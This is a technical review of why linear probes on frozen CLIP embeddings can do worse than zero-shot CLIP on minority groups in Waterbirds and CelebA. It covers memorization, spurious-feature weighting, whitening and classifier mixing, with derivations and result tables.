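Reweighting gives the rarest group more influence but adds no images to it, so a probe may still memorize the few it has. Such overfitting is a poor explanation for the drop on CelebA, where even the rarest group has 1,387 training images. It is more plausible on Waterbirds, where the rarest group has 56, but it probably cannot explain a score as low as 7.9%.

### How much a probe can memorize

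A linear classifier with $d$ weights and an intercept can fit any labels on $d+1$ points, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. An RN-50 probe could therefore memorize the labels of about 1,025 images if those were its only training examples.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 |
| Training images per RN-50 coordinate | 4.7 | 159 |
| Training images per ViT-L/14 coordinate | 6.2 | 212 |
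| Images in the smallest group | 56 | 1,387 |
| Smallest-group images per RN-50 coordinate | 0.05 | 1.4 |

The probe also has to memorize these images without harming its predictions for the rest. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the noise in image $i$'s embedding, meaning the part unrelated to the class or the spurious attribute, and let $y_i = \pm 1$ be the image's label. Adding $\alpha y_i\epsilon_i$ to the weight vector moves image $i$'s score towards its label by $\alpha\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert^2$, but also changes the score of every other image $j$ by $\alpha y_i\epsilon_i^\top\epsilon_j$. If the noise is spread evenly over $D$ directions, this side effect is typically $\sqrt D$ times smaller than the change to image $i$'s score. After $m$ such additions, the side effects on any one image add up to about $\sqrt{m/D}$ times that change.

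With $D=1{,}024$, that is 0.23 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 1.2 for the 1,387 blond men. Memorizing all the blond men this way would therefore disturb the other scores by more than the push itself.

Real embeddings leave a probe less room to memorize its training examples, because most of their variation lies in a few directions. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effective number of directions within a class for four CLIP backbones and a SigLIP model, dividing the square of the summed variances by the sum of the squared variances. The median was 32, for embeddings with 512 to 1,024 coordinates. With $D=32$, the side effects are 1.3 times the push even for 56 images. A probe can still memorize through the directions with little variance, but only with large weights, which a penalty discourages and SGD learns slowly. Overfitting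 is therefore mostly a risk for probes trained to convergence with a weak penalty, and much less of one for probes stopped early.

### Why memorizing the minority can be the cheaper solution

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why a classifier with enough parameters would memorize the minority examples instead of learning the class. It uses the toy model of core, spurious and noise coordinates introduced earlier. When a linear classifier can fit every training example, logistic regression with a vanishing penalty yields the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 toward its correct class.

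Memorizing has a price in this solution. If the noise part of each example has squared length $\sigma^2$, pushing one example's score by $s$ adds about $s^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared length of the weight vector. A classifier that relies on the spurious coordinate has to pay this only for the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. One that relies on a noisy core coordinate has to pay it for a fixed fraction of all $n$ examples, namely those whose core coordinate is too weak or misleading. For some constants $a$, $b$ and $c$, the two costs satisfy

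$$\lVert w_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2\le a+\frac{b\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2\ge \frac{c\,n}{\sigma^2}.$$

When the minority is small enough, a linear classifier can fit the training data with smaller weights by relying on the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is then at least two thirds, given enough noise coordinates. Their proof assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, while the ratio in Waterbirds is 19 to 1. It therefore shows that the mechanism exists but does not predict how large the effect is in Waterbirds.

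Their simulation has a milder imbalance, with the attribute matching the class in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. Each example has 100 core coordinates with a noise variance of 100 and 100 spurious coordinates with a noise variance of 1, so the attribute is much easier to read than the class. They fitted logistic regressions to varying numbers of random nonlinear features of these coordinates, weighting the groups equally. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. With many more features, it rose to about 55%, even though average error fell. Worst-group error did not rise with model size when the researchers removed the spurious signal or made the groups equal in size.

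They found the same pattern on Waterbirds with logistic regression on random features computed from a frozen ResNet-18, which is similar to a probe. With 90 features and equal group weights, the worst-group error was 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing. Models with enough features to fit every training image had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%. These models had their highest test errors on waterbirds on land, although they classified every training image in that group correctly.

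### Ordinary training fails without memorizing

These results are for equally weighted groups, whereas the probes that did worse than zero-shot CLIP minimized the plain average loss. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiments with that loss, model size made little difference. Worst-group error was about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA, even for models too small to memorize the minority. A stronger penalty on the weights did not help either. Extra capacity can let a model fit minority training images that it would otherwise get wrong, but in these experiments it did not cause the high error on new minority images under ordinary training.

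*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that ordinary training involves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on the spurious feature. Relying on the feature can lower test loss, so a classifier may use it even without overfitting.

Overfitting can still lower worst-group accuracy when the class is easy to predict. Holstege and colleagues ran the toy model with 1,000 examples and a core coordinate that separates the classes almost perfectly. A classifier with few noise coordinates should use the core coordinate, but worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell as they added noise coordinates. Waterbirds probably falls between the two simulations, since the best balanced CLIP probes classify 84% to 87% of the worst group correctly.

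The 44% error on Waterbirds is also a rough measure of the harm from memorizing. It means a worst-group accuracy of 56%, close to the 57% to 72% of the CLIP probes that beat zero-shot classification. This was true even of the models that had fitted every training image. A probe on RN-50 embeddings could behave differently from one on ResNet-18 features, but memorizing the minority would have to do far more harm there to lower accuracy to 7.9%.

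### Probes with 1 to 16 images per class

Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP had about the same average accuracy as a linear probe (logistic regression) trained on four labeled images per class. They also estimated how many images per class a probe needs to match zero-shot CLIP on each dataset, by interpolating between the results of probes trained on 1 to 16 images per class and on the full data. The estimates ranged from less than 1 to 184, with a median of 5.4 and a mean of 20.8. The estimate for ImageNet was 16.

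"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" suggests that a text prompt states the class directly, while a probe has to infer it from examples. One photograph contains many visual concepts, so a single example cannot show which of them defines the class.

By this standard, neither Waterbirds nor CelebA is small. Their rarer classes have 1,113 and 24,267 training images, well above the highest break-even point. As expected from these figures, the probes beat zero-shot CLIP on average accuracy on both datasets.

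Later work found that the early few-shot probes were weak baselines. Huang, Shakeri and colleagues (2024), in *LP++*, gave the probe access to the text embeddings. The weight vector for class $c$ is

$$w_c=a_c+\alpha_c v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the text embedding and training learns both the vector $a_c$ and the multiplier $\alpha_c$. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) compares this method with a standard probe. On one dataset, the standard probe scored 68.9% with one image per class and LP++ scored 88.6%. With 16 images per class, the scores were 91.1% and 92.7%, so the advantage had shrunk from 20 points to less than 2.

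Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, start the probe from the zero-shot weights. They found that this, together with augmented images and weights rescaled to unit length, beat more complicated methods unless researchers tuned those methods separately for each dataset. Their full method, CLAP, also adds a penalty $\lambda_c\lVert v_c-w_c\rVert^2$ for moving away from the text embedding, with a separate strength $\lambda_c$ for each class. Radford and colleagues had tried a similar penalty in 2021, but their tuning often made it so strong that the probe reproduced the zero-shot classifier.

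Li and colleagues compared these methods on nine datasets and five backbones, without using validation images for tuning. The table gives average accuracy by the number of training images per class:

| Classifier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Nearest class mean, images only | 40.9 | 52.5 | 61.5 | 67.6 | 71.3 |
| LP++ | 66.6 | 70.3 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
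| CLAP | 69.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.5 |

Both probes that use the text embeddings need only one image per class to beat zero-shot CLIP, while the classifier that uses only images needs between four and eight, close to the original estimate for probes. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, LP++ and CLAP reached 74.8% with 16 images per class, compared with 68.1% for zero-shot CLIP. The early results therefore overstated how much data a linear classifier needs. But most of the difference disappears as the data grow, so a weak few-shot baseline is not a reason to distrust a converged probe trained on thousands of images.

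Average accuracy on these benchmarks does not show what happens to minority groups. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a small set of training images can have biases that lead to spurious correlations. Based on the group sizes, a random sample of 16 waterbirds from the Waterbirds training set has a 44% chance of including none on land, and a random sample of 16 blond people from CelebA has a 39% chance of including no men. A probe trained on such a sample has no counterexamples for that class, much like the probes trained on Waterbirds-100%, which fell below zero-shot CLIP. Starting from text-based weights may reduce the harm but doesn't always prevent it. Zhu and colleagues report starting their MetaShift probes from the zero-shot weights, and those probes still lost worst-group accuracy.

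### Waterbirds with 100 and 250 images

Zhang and Ré measured worst-group accuracy with very little training data, but they tested their contrastive adapter, which uses frozen CLIP embeddings, rather than a linear probe. They cut the Waterbirds training set to 250 and then 100 images, keeping 5% of each class on the mismatched background. With 100 images, the smallest group had one photograph. They compared the adapter with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with SSA (Spread Spurious Attribute).

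With 100 images, the adapter's worst-group accuracy was 20.8 points above that of zero-shot CLIP, while the ResNet-50's was 17.6 points below. The adapter beat the ResNet-50 by 42.6 points with 100 images and by 25.9 with 250. (The first of these differences doesn't quite fit the comparison with zero-shot CLIP, which implies 38.4 points.)

The adapter's result shows that a classifier trained on CLIP embeddings of few images need not score below zero-shot CLIP. However, the adapter had advantages over an ordinary probe because it used the text embeddings and oversampled the images that zero-shot CLIP misclassified. If Zhang and Ré kept the full validation set for choosing the adapter's settings, they also had 133 labeled waterbirds on land there, compared with one in the training set.

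The ResNet-50's result is even weaker evidence about probes. Fine-tuning adjusted about 25.6 million weights to fit 100 images, starting from a network that had not been trained on CLIP's data. An ordinary probe fitted to the same 100 images could have higher or lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP.

### Too few or too outnumbered

CelebA's training set has enough blond men for a classifier to do well on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a small ResNet on about 3.4% of the training data, with 1,387 people from each group. Worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with more than 50% for ordinary training on the full set. The two training sets had the same number of blond men and differed only in the number of other people. The balanced CLIP probes reached about 90% worst-group accuracy with no more than those 1,387 blond men.

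A CelebA probe should also overfit only slightly. In standard theory, a logistic regression with $d$ weights and many more training examples, $n$, has an expected difference between test and training loss of about $d/n$ per example. For RN-50 embeddings, that is 0.006 on CelebA, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct class by 0.6%. Even if the effect were ten times as large for blond men, it would lower that probability by only 6%. On Waterbirds, $d/n$ is 0.21, which is large enough for overfitting to matter and to make the approximation unreliable.

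Dai and Joshi trained probes on CelebA for only one epoch, using each photograph once, so the probes had little chance to memorize individual photographs. The probes still misclassified more than half of the blond men in the test set.

Waterbirds is harder to judge because none of the CLIP probe experiments described here reports the probes' accuracy on the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. If the RN-50 probe classified nearly all of them correctly and only 7.9% of the worst test group, that would be strong evidence of memorizing. The closest available figure comes from Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the ordinary classifier that JTT trains first misclassified 44 of the 56 images and so had memorized at most 12. But JTT usually stops training that classifier early, and a probe trained to convergence might have fitted many more.

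## Whether the probe gives spurious features more weight

A probe that neither memorizes its training images nor stops early can still do badly on a minority group, because using the spurious attribute improves its average accuracy. Whether its accuracy on that group falls below zero-shot CLIP's depends on how much weight the text prompts already give the attribute. Experiments that remove information about the background or a person's sex from CLIP embeddings show that probes use both, but show less clearly that probes use them more than zero-shot CLIP does.

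### A drop with balanced classes and unlimited data

Suppose half of all images belong to class $y=1$ and half to class $y=-1$. Each image has a core feature $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1, and an attribute $a=\pm1$, which equals $y$ in 95% of images. Within each class, $x$ and $a$ are independent.

The core feature multiplies the odds of class 1 by

$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}=e^{2x}.$$

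The attribute multiplies them by $0.95/0.05=19$ when $a=1$ and by $1/19$ when $a=-1$. The classes are equally common, so the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid x,a)}{P(y=-1\mid x,a)}=2x+(\ln 19)\,a\approx 2x+2.94a.$$

This is a linear score, so a logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these weights. No other rule has a higher average accuracy.

For a minority image with $y=1$ and $a=-1$, the rule is right only when $x>1.47$, which has probability $\Phi(1-1.47)=32\%$. For a majority image with $y=1$ and $a=1$, it is right when $x>-1.47$, which has probability 99.3%. Its average accuracy is $0.95\times99.3+0.05\times31.8=96\%$. A rule that uses only the core feature predicts class 1 when $x>0$ and is right 84% of the time in every group. Using the attribute therefore raises average accuracy from 84% to 96% and lowers minority accuracy from 84% to 32%, without class imbalance,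 a small sample or incomplete training.

Other weights on the attribute give these accuracies, with the weight on the core feature fixed at 2:

| Weight on the attribute | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 1 | 69.1 | 93.3 | 92.1 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 97.7 | 95.3 |
| 2.94 (best average) | 31.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 99.98 | 95.3 |

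A zero-shot classifier could have any of these weights, since its prompts don't depend on the 95%. Training a probe lowers minority accuracy by 37 points if the zero-shot weight is 1 and raises it by 25 points if the weight is 5, so the same mechanism can produce a drop on one dataset and a gain on another. Average accuracy is a poor guide to the weight because it is the same for weights of 2 and 5, although minority accuracy differs by 43 points.

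The minority loses less accuracy when the core feature is clearer. If the standard deviation of $x$ is 0.5 instead of 1, a rule that uses only the core feature is right 97.7% of the time, and the best rule still gets 89.7% of the minority right. An encoder that makes the class easier to read can therefore reduce the minority's loss even if the attribute is just as visible.

### Why a penalized probe favors high-variance directions

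In the example above, the probe uses the attribute only as much as the data justify. A penalty on the weights can push it further. Holstege and colleagues explain why by splitting the embedding into the directions $e_k$ in which it varies independently, the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. The variance along each direction is the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. For a centered embedding $u$, define

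$$z_k=\frac{e_k^\top u}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}},\qquad v_k=\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,e_k^\top w.$$

Each $z_k$ has variance 1, and $v_k$ measures how much direction $k$ contributes to the score. The score and the squared length of the weight vector become

$$w^\top u=\sum_k v_kz_k,\qquad \lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A contribution of a given size therefore adds less to the norm of the weight vector when it comes from a direction with a large variance. This affects a probe with an ordinary L2 penalty $\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$. It also affects an unpenalized probe on perfectly separable classes, because training then favors the shortest weight vector that fits every example.

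For example, suppose two directions predict the class equally well, with variances of 25 and 1, and their contributions must add up to 1. Minimizing $v_1^2/25+v_2^2$ gives $v_1=25/26$ and $v_2=1/26$, so 96% of the probe's score comes from the high-variance direction. If that direction is the background, the probe is less accurate on birds whose background doesn't match their class.

*Whitening* rescales the embedding so that every direction has the same variance, so the probe is trained on the $z_k$. The penalty becomes $\tau\sum_k v_k^2$, and the two directions in the example contribute equally. Whitening removes the advantage of a large variance but not the information in the attribute. If a linear rule cannot separate the classes and there is no penalty, whitening does not change the predictions of a converged probe. The probe in the 95% example would still classify 32% of the minority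 correctly.

Holstege and colleagues derive the whitened probe's weights for their toy model, with balanced classes and more noise coordinates than training examples. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of both the core and the spurious feature around their means, before the spurious one is scaled up, and let $\rho$ be twice the agreement rate minus 1. The spurious feature's contribution, relative to that of the core feature, approaches

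$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}.$$

The ratio no longer depends on the scale of the spurious feature. With the values in their simulation ($\sigma=0.1$ and 90% agreement), it is 0.02, so the probe relies almost entirely on the core feature. With $\sigma=1$ and 95% agreement, it is 0.76. Whitening works well in the simulation largely because the core feature has almost no noise.

They also tested whitening on image and text benchmarks. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, extracted its final features, and fitted class-weighted logistic regressions to convergence. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing, while scaling each coordinate separately lowered it, to 23.6 points below whitening. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA. They used class weights both with and without whitening, so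 class imbalance does not explain the gains.

Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and the spurious attribute is the presence of negation words. Whitening did move the classifier towards directions with lower variance, but Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may be necessary for the task.

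None of their four encoders was a CLIP model, and they fine-tuned each one on the benchmark before fitting the probe. Fine-tuning can enlarge the spurious feature and make the training images separable, and both changes give whitening more to correct. A probe on frozen CLIP embeddings of CelebA probably cannot separate the 162,770 faces, so whitening should change the probe little if it has converged and the penalty is weak.

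Whitening could matter more for a probe whose training stops early. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions fastest, so stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty. Zhang and Ré's 2022 probe had a negligible penalty but may not have converged. Repeating their SGD run on whitened RN-50 embeddings would show whether favoring high-variance directions contributed to the 11.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

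### Two skews when the core feature is perfect

A probe can rely on a spurious attribute even when the core feature predicts the class perfectly. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) attribute this to two properties of the training data. One is *geometric skew*, which means that using the attribute and memorizing the few exceptions through noise can take a shorter weight vector than fitting every example without the attribute. Training that favors short weight vectors can therefore lead the probe to use the attribute.

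The *statistical skew* concerns training time. Let the core feature equal $y$ exactly and let the attribute equal $y$ in 95% of examples. With an exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss once the scores are large, gradient descent minimizes

$$0.95\,e^{-(w_c+w_s)}+0.05\,e^{-(w_c-w_s)}.$$

The spurious weight $w_s$ settles at $\tfrac12\ln19=1.47$, while the core weight $w_c$ keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. If time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, $w_s$ falls to a fifth of $w_c$ after about 3,600 units and to a tenth after about 5.7 million. The spurious attribute's share of the weight approaches zero, but no realistic training run gets close. This classifier still classifies the minority group correctly, because $w_c$ exceeds $w_s$ throughout. The remaining spurious weight causes errors only when the core feature is weak in a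 test image.

The Waterbirds and CelebA embeddings fit the 95% example better, since images with an ambiguous bird type or hair color are common. On these datasets, more training does not remove the probe's weight on the spurious attribute.

### How much zero-shot CLIP already relies on the attribute

Spurious attributes are easy to predict from CLIP embeddings. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used text prompts to predict them with a large CLIP Vision Transformer. Worst-group accuracy was 90.6% for the background in Waterbirds and 95.0% for the spurious attribute in CelebA. When the same model predicted the classes, worst-group accuracy was only 59.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on CelebA.

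They explain this with a theory of CLIP's own training, which adds noise coordinates to the model from the 95% example. In the theory, some captions describe the class and others describe the attribute. If waterbirds usually appear on water, "waterbird" and "water" go with nearly the same images, so the text encoder learns nearly the same vector for both. When the core feature is noisy, the image encoder also puts more weight on the attribute. The zero-shot classifier then does worse than chance on the minority, even with unlimited pretraining data.

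The theory assumes that the web has the same correlation as the benchmark. That is plausible for birds and water but less so for blond hair and sex, because the web contains many captioned pictures of blond men. Neither worst-group score was below chance, so the theory overstates the problem for real CLIP models.

Dai and Joshi found signs of this overlap in real embeddings. They compared "a photo of a camel" with 800 to 1,000 images per type of scene, none of which showed a camel. The prompt was more similar to deserts than to pastures, and the reverse was true for "a photo of a cow". Polar bears with glaciers and pandas with bamboo forests gave similar results, while "a photo of a dog" showed no comparable difference in similarity between forests and deserts. Since a zero-shot classifier's weight vector is the difference between two prompt embeddings, a camel-or-cow classifier would weight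 an empty desert toward "camel".

CLIP's accuracy on photographs of animals can depend on the background. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background. A CLIP model trained on LAION data recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Across all the animals, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 85.4% on the easier backgrounds to 70.3% on the harder ones, and that of ViT-B/32 fell from 69.1% to 45.6%. These drops are larger than they would be for randomly chosen animals, because Wang and colleagues kept only animals on which the LAION model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds.

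A probe therefore starts from a classifier that already uses the background. With Setlur and colleagues' own linear classifiers, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.4% to 70.7% on Waterbirds but fell from 77.7% to 54.8% on CelebA. The 95% example predicts this result if the prompts give the background more weight, and sex less, than would maximize average accuracy. Their paper describes the CelebA task as predicting sex from hair color, the reverse of the usual setup. However, the average accuracies of 95.0% for the class and 99.2% for the attribute fit the usual setup, where sex is the attribute, because sex is easier to recognize than hair color.

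### Removing the background from Waterbirds embeddings

Dai and Joshi also tested how much each classifier depends on the background. They encoded a background image as a vector $b$ and removed its direction from the bird photograph's embedding $u$:

$$u_{\perp}=u-\frac{b^\top u}{b^\top b}\,b.$$

They left the classifiers unchanged, and the probes had seen only unmodified embeddings in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

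| Image whose direction they removed | ViT, zero-shot | ViT, probe | ResNet, zero-shot | ResNet, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 72.3 | 36.1 | 61.4 |
| A random scene | 42.7 | 70.1 | 48.3 | 61.8 |
| A random scene of the right type (land or water) | 54.8 | 81.9 | 66.8 | 73.5 |
| The photograph's own background | 55.5 | 88.2 | 75.2 | 79.3 |

Both classifiers use the background. With the Vision Transformer, removing the photograph's own background raised the zero-shot score by 20 points and the probe's by 16. With the ResNet, the gains were 39 and 18 points. But removing a random scene also raised the zero-shot scores, which suggests that part of the gain came from a shift in the threshold. Compared with removing a random scene, removing the photograph's own background gained 13 points for zero-shot CLIP and 18 for the probe with the Vision Transformer, and 27 and 17 with the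 ResNet. The experiment therefore gives no consistent sign that the probe relies on the background more than zero-shot CLIP does.

Surprisingly, zero-shot worst-group accuracy fell from 35.7% to 17.5% with the Vision Transformer and from 36.1% to 26.6% with the ResNet when Dai and Joshi removed the text embedding of "a photo of land" or "a photo of waterbody", whichever matched the background. If the text embeddings for "waterbird" and "waterbody" overlap, as in Setlur and colleagues' theory, removing the background also removes information about the bird. More specific prompts such as "a photo of ocean" raised accuracy to 46.6% and 44.2%, so the overlap seems to depend on the wording.

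Group accuracies offer another way to compare the two classifiers. If the scores in each group follow normal distributions with the same spread, the influence of the background within one class is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy, matching})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy, mismatched}),$$

measured in standard deviations of the score. Moving the threshold does not change it. In the 95% example, it equals 2.94.

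Yang and colleagues' zero-shot ViT-L/14 correctly classified 55.6% of waterbirds on water and 34.0% of waterbirds on land, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. After they trained the projection layer by ERM, which still gives a linear rule on frozen features, worst-group accuracy was 58.1% and average accuracy was 96.8%. If waterbirds on land were still the worst group, the average implies that accuracy for waterbirds on water was at least 87.7%, a difference of at least 0.96 standard deviations. Training may therefore have increased the background's influence among waterbirds while raising accuracy on both backgrounds. Among landbirds, the zero-shot difference was already 1.16 standard deviations, so the background's influence may not have increased for both classes. A rise in worst-group accuracy does not by itself show that a classifier relies less on the spurious attribute.

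### Removing sex from CelebA embeddings

Dai and Joshi's CelebA results with a same-sex bald celebrity and a bird photograph left open how much of the probe's improvement came from sex and how much from the threshold. Two more of their controls, a meaningless text and a bald celebrity of the opposite sex, narrow this down:

| Direction removed | ViT probe, worst group | ResNet probe, worst group |
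|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 38.9 |
| A bird photograph | 58.9 | 55.6 |
| A meaningless string of characters | 61.7 | 50.6 |
| A bald celebrity of the opposite sex | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| A bald celebrity of the same sex | 83.9 | 83.3 |

A bald celebrity of either sex shares many properties with the test photograph, such as being a portrait of a face. The difference between the last two rows is therefore the best estimate of the effect of sex: 17 points with both backbones, or 31 of the 180 blond men. This estimate is only approximate because the two bald celebrities may differ in more than sex. The rest of the improvement, 19 points with the Vision Transformer and 27 with the ResNet, probably comes from the threshold or from other features of portraits. Dai and Joshi report no matching zero-shot results for CelebA, so the experiment shows that the probe uses sex but not whether it does so more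 than the prompts do.

### Encoders trained to ignore the background

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* trains the encoder to remove background information from its embeddings. It pastes an object onto many random scenes and averages the embeddings, which largely cancels out the scenes. It then trains the encoder to map the object on any background to that average. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after this training. The two probe columns differ in how many of the probe's training images have matching backgrounds.

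| Encoder and dataset | Zero-shot | Probe, 95% matching | Probe, 100% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION CLIP, Waterbirds | 51.3 → 72.1 | 61.6 → 92.1 | 24.5 → 91.8 |
| SigLIP 2, Waterbirds | 50.9 → 59.1 | 67.4 → 93.2 | 21.9 → 92.7 |
| LAION CLIP, COCO gender | 48.3 → 57.1 | 23.4 → 75.7 | 5.3 → 74.7 |
| SigLIP 2, COCO gender | 64.2 → 71.8 | 32.3 → 75.8 | 9.3 → 75.3 |

When every training background matched the label, the probe did much worse with the original encoders, but its accuracy changed by at most one point with the new ones. The labels and the correlation in the training set were the same for both sets of encoders, so the probes on the original encoders must have lost accuracy because of the background information in the embedding.

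The COCO gender results are the clearest sign that a probe can add to CLIP's reliance on the background. With 5% counterexamples, the new encoders raised the probe's score by 44 to 52 points but the zero-shot score by only 8 or 9, so the background had apparently lowered the probe's score far more. On Waterbirds the two gains are closer, especially for LAION CLIP, where they are 31 and 21 points.

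The new encoders may also represent birds and people better, because their extra training used many cutouts of them. Control encoders were trained on the same composite images with an ordinary classification loss. Probes on these reached 82.7% on Waterbirds with LAION CLIP and 73.8% on COCO gender, so exposure to random backgrounds accounts for much of the gain. The extra training could also have weakened the match between images and text, which would lower the zero-shot scores and exaggerate their contrast with the probe.

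### Mixing the probe with the zero-shot classifier

WiSE-FT tests what lies between the two classifiers. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) defines the mixture as

$$w_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{zero-shot}}+\alpha\,w_{\text{trained}},$$

and recommends $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the test data. On ImageNet and five shifted versions of it, the best fixed $\alpha$ was on average at most 0.4 points better. Zhang and Ré instead tuned $\alpha$ for each dataset when they mixed the zero-shot classifier with their probe, and got these worst-group accuracies:

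| Dataset | RN-50, zero-shot | RN-50, probe | RN-50, mixture | ViT-L/14, zero-shot | ViT-L/14, probe | ViT-L/14, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.0 | 11.9 | 85.6 | 62.1 | 28.3 | 80.0 |
| Waterbirds | 36.6 or 49.8 | 7.9 | 49.8 | 25.7 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1 | 51.3 | 58.2 | 72.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Living-17 | 6.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 4.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |

Mixing the weights of two linear classifiers also mixes their scores. With two classes, the mixture classifies an image correctly if both classifiers do and incorrectly if both are wrong. It can beat both on the worst group only if they misclassify different images.

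On CelebA, zero-shot RN-50 labels too many people as blond, and the probe labels too few men as blond. A mixture of the two corrects both errors, reaching 85.6% accuracy on the worst group and 88.6% on average. Some of this improvement must come from a change in threshold. But in the normal-distribution model of hair color, shifting only the probe's threshold gave at most 77% on the worst group, with about the same average. The mixture's higher score suggests that the zero-shot weights also reduced the probe's reliance on sex, though better hair-color features could have helped too.

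On Waterbirds with RN-50, no mixture of the probe and the zero-shot classifier beat the zero-shot classifier alone, if the zero-shot score was the 49.8% in the appendix. This is plausible because both classifiers rely on the background and so misclassify many of the same birds. In the 95% example, mixing two rules with attribute weights of 2 and 5 gives a rule with a weight in between, which never does better on the minority than the rule with a weight of 2.

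The mixture's gain on CelebA may not come from relying less on a spurious attribute, because averaging two imperfect classifiers can help even without one. With RN-50, the mixture also beat both classifiers on CIFAR-10.02, where the group hardly predicts the class. Mixing the weight vectors and then tuning the threshold separately for each mixture would show how much of the CelebA gain comes from a better direction.

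Mixing the weights of whole networks has less predictable results, because it does not mix their scores in the same proportion. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports WiSE-FT results for both encoders on both versions of each dataset. The mixture's worst-group accuracy was between those of zero-shot and LP-FT in six of the eight cases, above both in one, and below both in one. With LAION CLIP on COCO gender with 5% counterexamples, it was 57.4%, compared with 48.3% for zero-shot and 54.2% for LP-FT. On Waterbirds with no counterexamples, it was 22.0%, compared with 51.3% for zero-shot and 23.8% for LP-FT.
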